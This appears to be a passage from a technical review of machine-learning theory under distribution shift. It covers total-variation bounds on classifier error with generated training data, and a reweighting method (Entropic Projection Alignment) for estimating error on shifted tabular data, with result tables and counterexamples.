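In November 2026, a study of generated training data tested TV more directly. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, trained image classifiers on real images plus images from a generator, and tested them on real images. Each generator had learned only from the classifier's own training set. With α generated images per real one, their bound on how far a classifier's error can exceed the lowest error in its class contains the term

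( 2α / (1 + α) ) × TV(real, generated)

so generators farther from the real data should help less.

Kua and Song could not calculate the TV, so they bounded it from below by the difference between a classifier's error on real and on generated images. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*, had proved that this difference can't exceed TV for any classifier. Kua and Song took the largest difference over 36 classifiers for each generator. The table compares this lower bound with the change in accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, when they added one generated image per real image. Without generated images, ConvNeXt-V2 was the least accurate of their four classifiers and ResNet-18 the most accurate.

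| Generator | Lower bound on TV | ConvNeXt-V2, change in points | ResNet-18, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model (VP-SDE) | 0.08 | +9.5 | −0.8 |
| Flow matching | 0.16 | +7.7 | −1.7 |
| Diffusion model (DDPM) | 0.17 | +5.4 | −0.7 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.70 | +0.6 | −4.0 |

For ConvNeXt-V2, the order is exactly as the theory suggests. Across all classifiers and mixing ratios, generators with a larger lower bound tended to improve accuracy less on five of the six datasets (all but Fashion-MNIST). Part of this relation may be an artefact, because Kua and Song used some of the same test errors to calculate both the lower bounds and the accuracy gains.

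The bound is vacuous. For the autoencoder, the TV term alone is at least 0.70, although adding the autoencoder's images slightly improved ConvNeXt-V2. Another term depends on how much replacing one training image can change the classifier's loss on any image. For 0-1 loss, the only available limit on this change is the trivial one of 1, which makes the term more than 100 on CIFAR-100, not counting an unspecified constant. Kua and Song use the bound only to explain trends.

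Their results on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, suggest that the true TV would be a worse predictor than the lower bound. About 67% of the real images belong to one class, but the generators produced all seven classes equally often, about 14% each, so the true TV is at least 0.67 − 0.14 = 0.53 for every generator. The differences measured with the 36 classifiers were only 0.21 to 0.40. Adding rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of real images, again in equal numbers per class, also gives a TV above 0.5, yet it raised the accuracy of one classifier, Swin-T, from 77.3% to 79.8%, while adding images from the DDPM generator lowered it. Here the lower bound is more informative because it counts only differences that affect a trained classifier's errors, but it can't replace TV in a guarantee.

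### Accurate estimates without a guarantee

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) estimates the target error directly for tabular data, such as census or credit records. It divides each feature, and the model's predictions, into ten bins, then reweights the source examples so that every bin has the same share as in the target. Among all weightings that do this, it chooses the one closest in KL to the original source. The estimate is the weighted source error. Unlike importance weighting, the method never estimates the full density ratio, and this keeps the weights from concentrating on a few examples.

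They tested the method on 292 covariate shifts from three datasets. To create a shift, they usually split the data at the median of one feature and moved a random tenth of one half into the other. The enlarged half was the source, and the rest of the other half was the target. They measured a model's error as the average difference between its predicted probability and the true label. On the shifts that raised this error the most, by 0.11 to 0.21, their estimates were off by 0.009 on average, compared with 0.026 for estimates using weights from a domain discriminator.

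For each of these median splits, the largest density ratio is 11 and the TV is 0.91. The TV bound is therefore vacuous for any model with a source error above 0.09, even though the same unlabelled data allow an estimate within about one percentage point.

The estimates were less accurate when the labels shifted as well. They were off by 0.055 on average for shifts between states and years in census data that raised the error by 0.24 to 0.34. The competing methods with results on these shifts were off by at least 0.16. Even on the covariate shifts, the method failed to flag almost a quarter of those that increased the error.

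Averages like these describe only the shifts tested and don't bound the error under a new one. To bound that error, Amoukou and colleagues use the familiar result that the estimate differs from the target error by at most the discrepancy between the reweighted source and the target, plus λ. They prove that the discrepancy vanishes if the matched features can express every possible disagreement between two models in the class. Ten bins per feature can't do this for decision trees, which they used, so some unknown discrepancy remains.

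They also give an example in which reweighting the source to match only the target's mean leaves the bound vacuous. The reweighted source has half its probability at −1 and half at +1, and the target has half at −2 and half at +2. Both means are 0, but two threshold classifiers with cutoffs at −1.5 and 1.5 disagree on every source point and on no target point, so the discrepancy is 1.

Even with perfect matching, λ remains, and its size can't be determined from unlabelled target data, because the method would return the same estimate if every target label were reversed.
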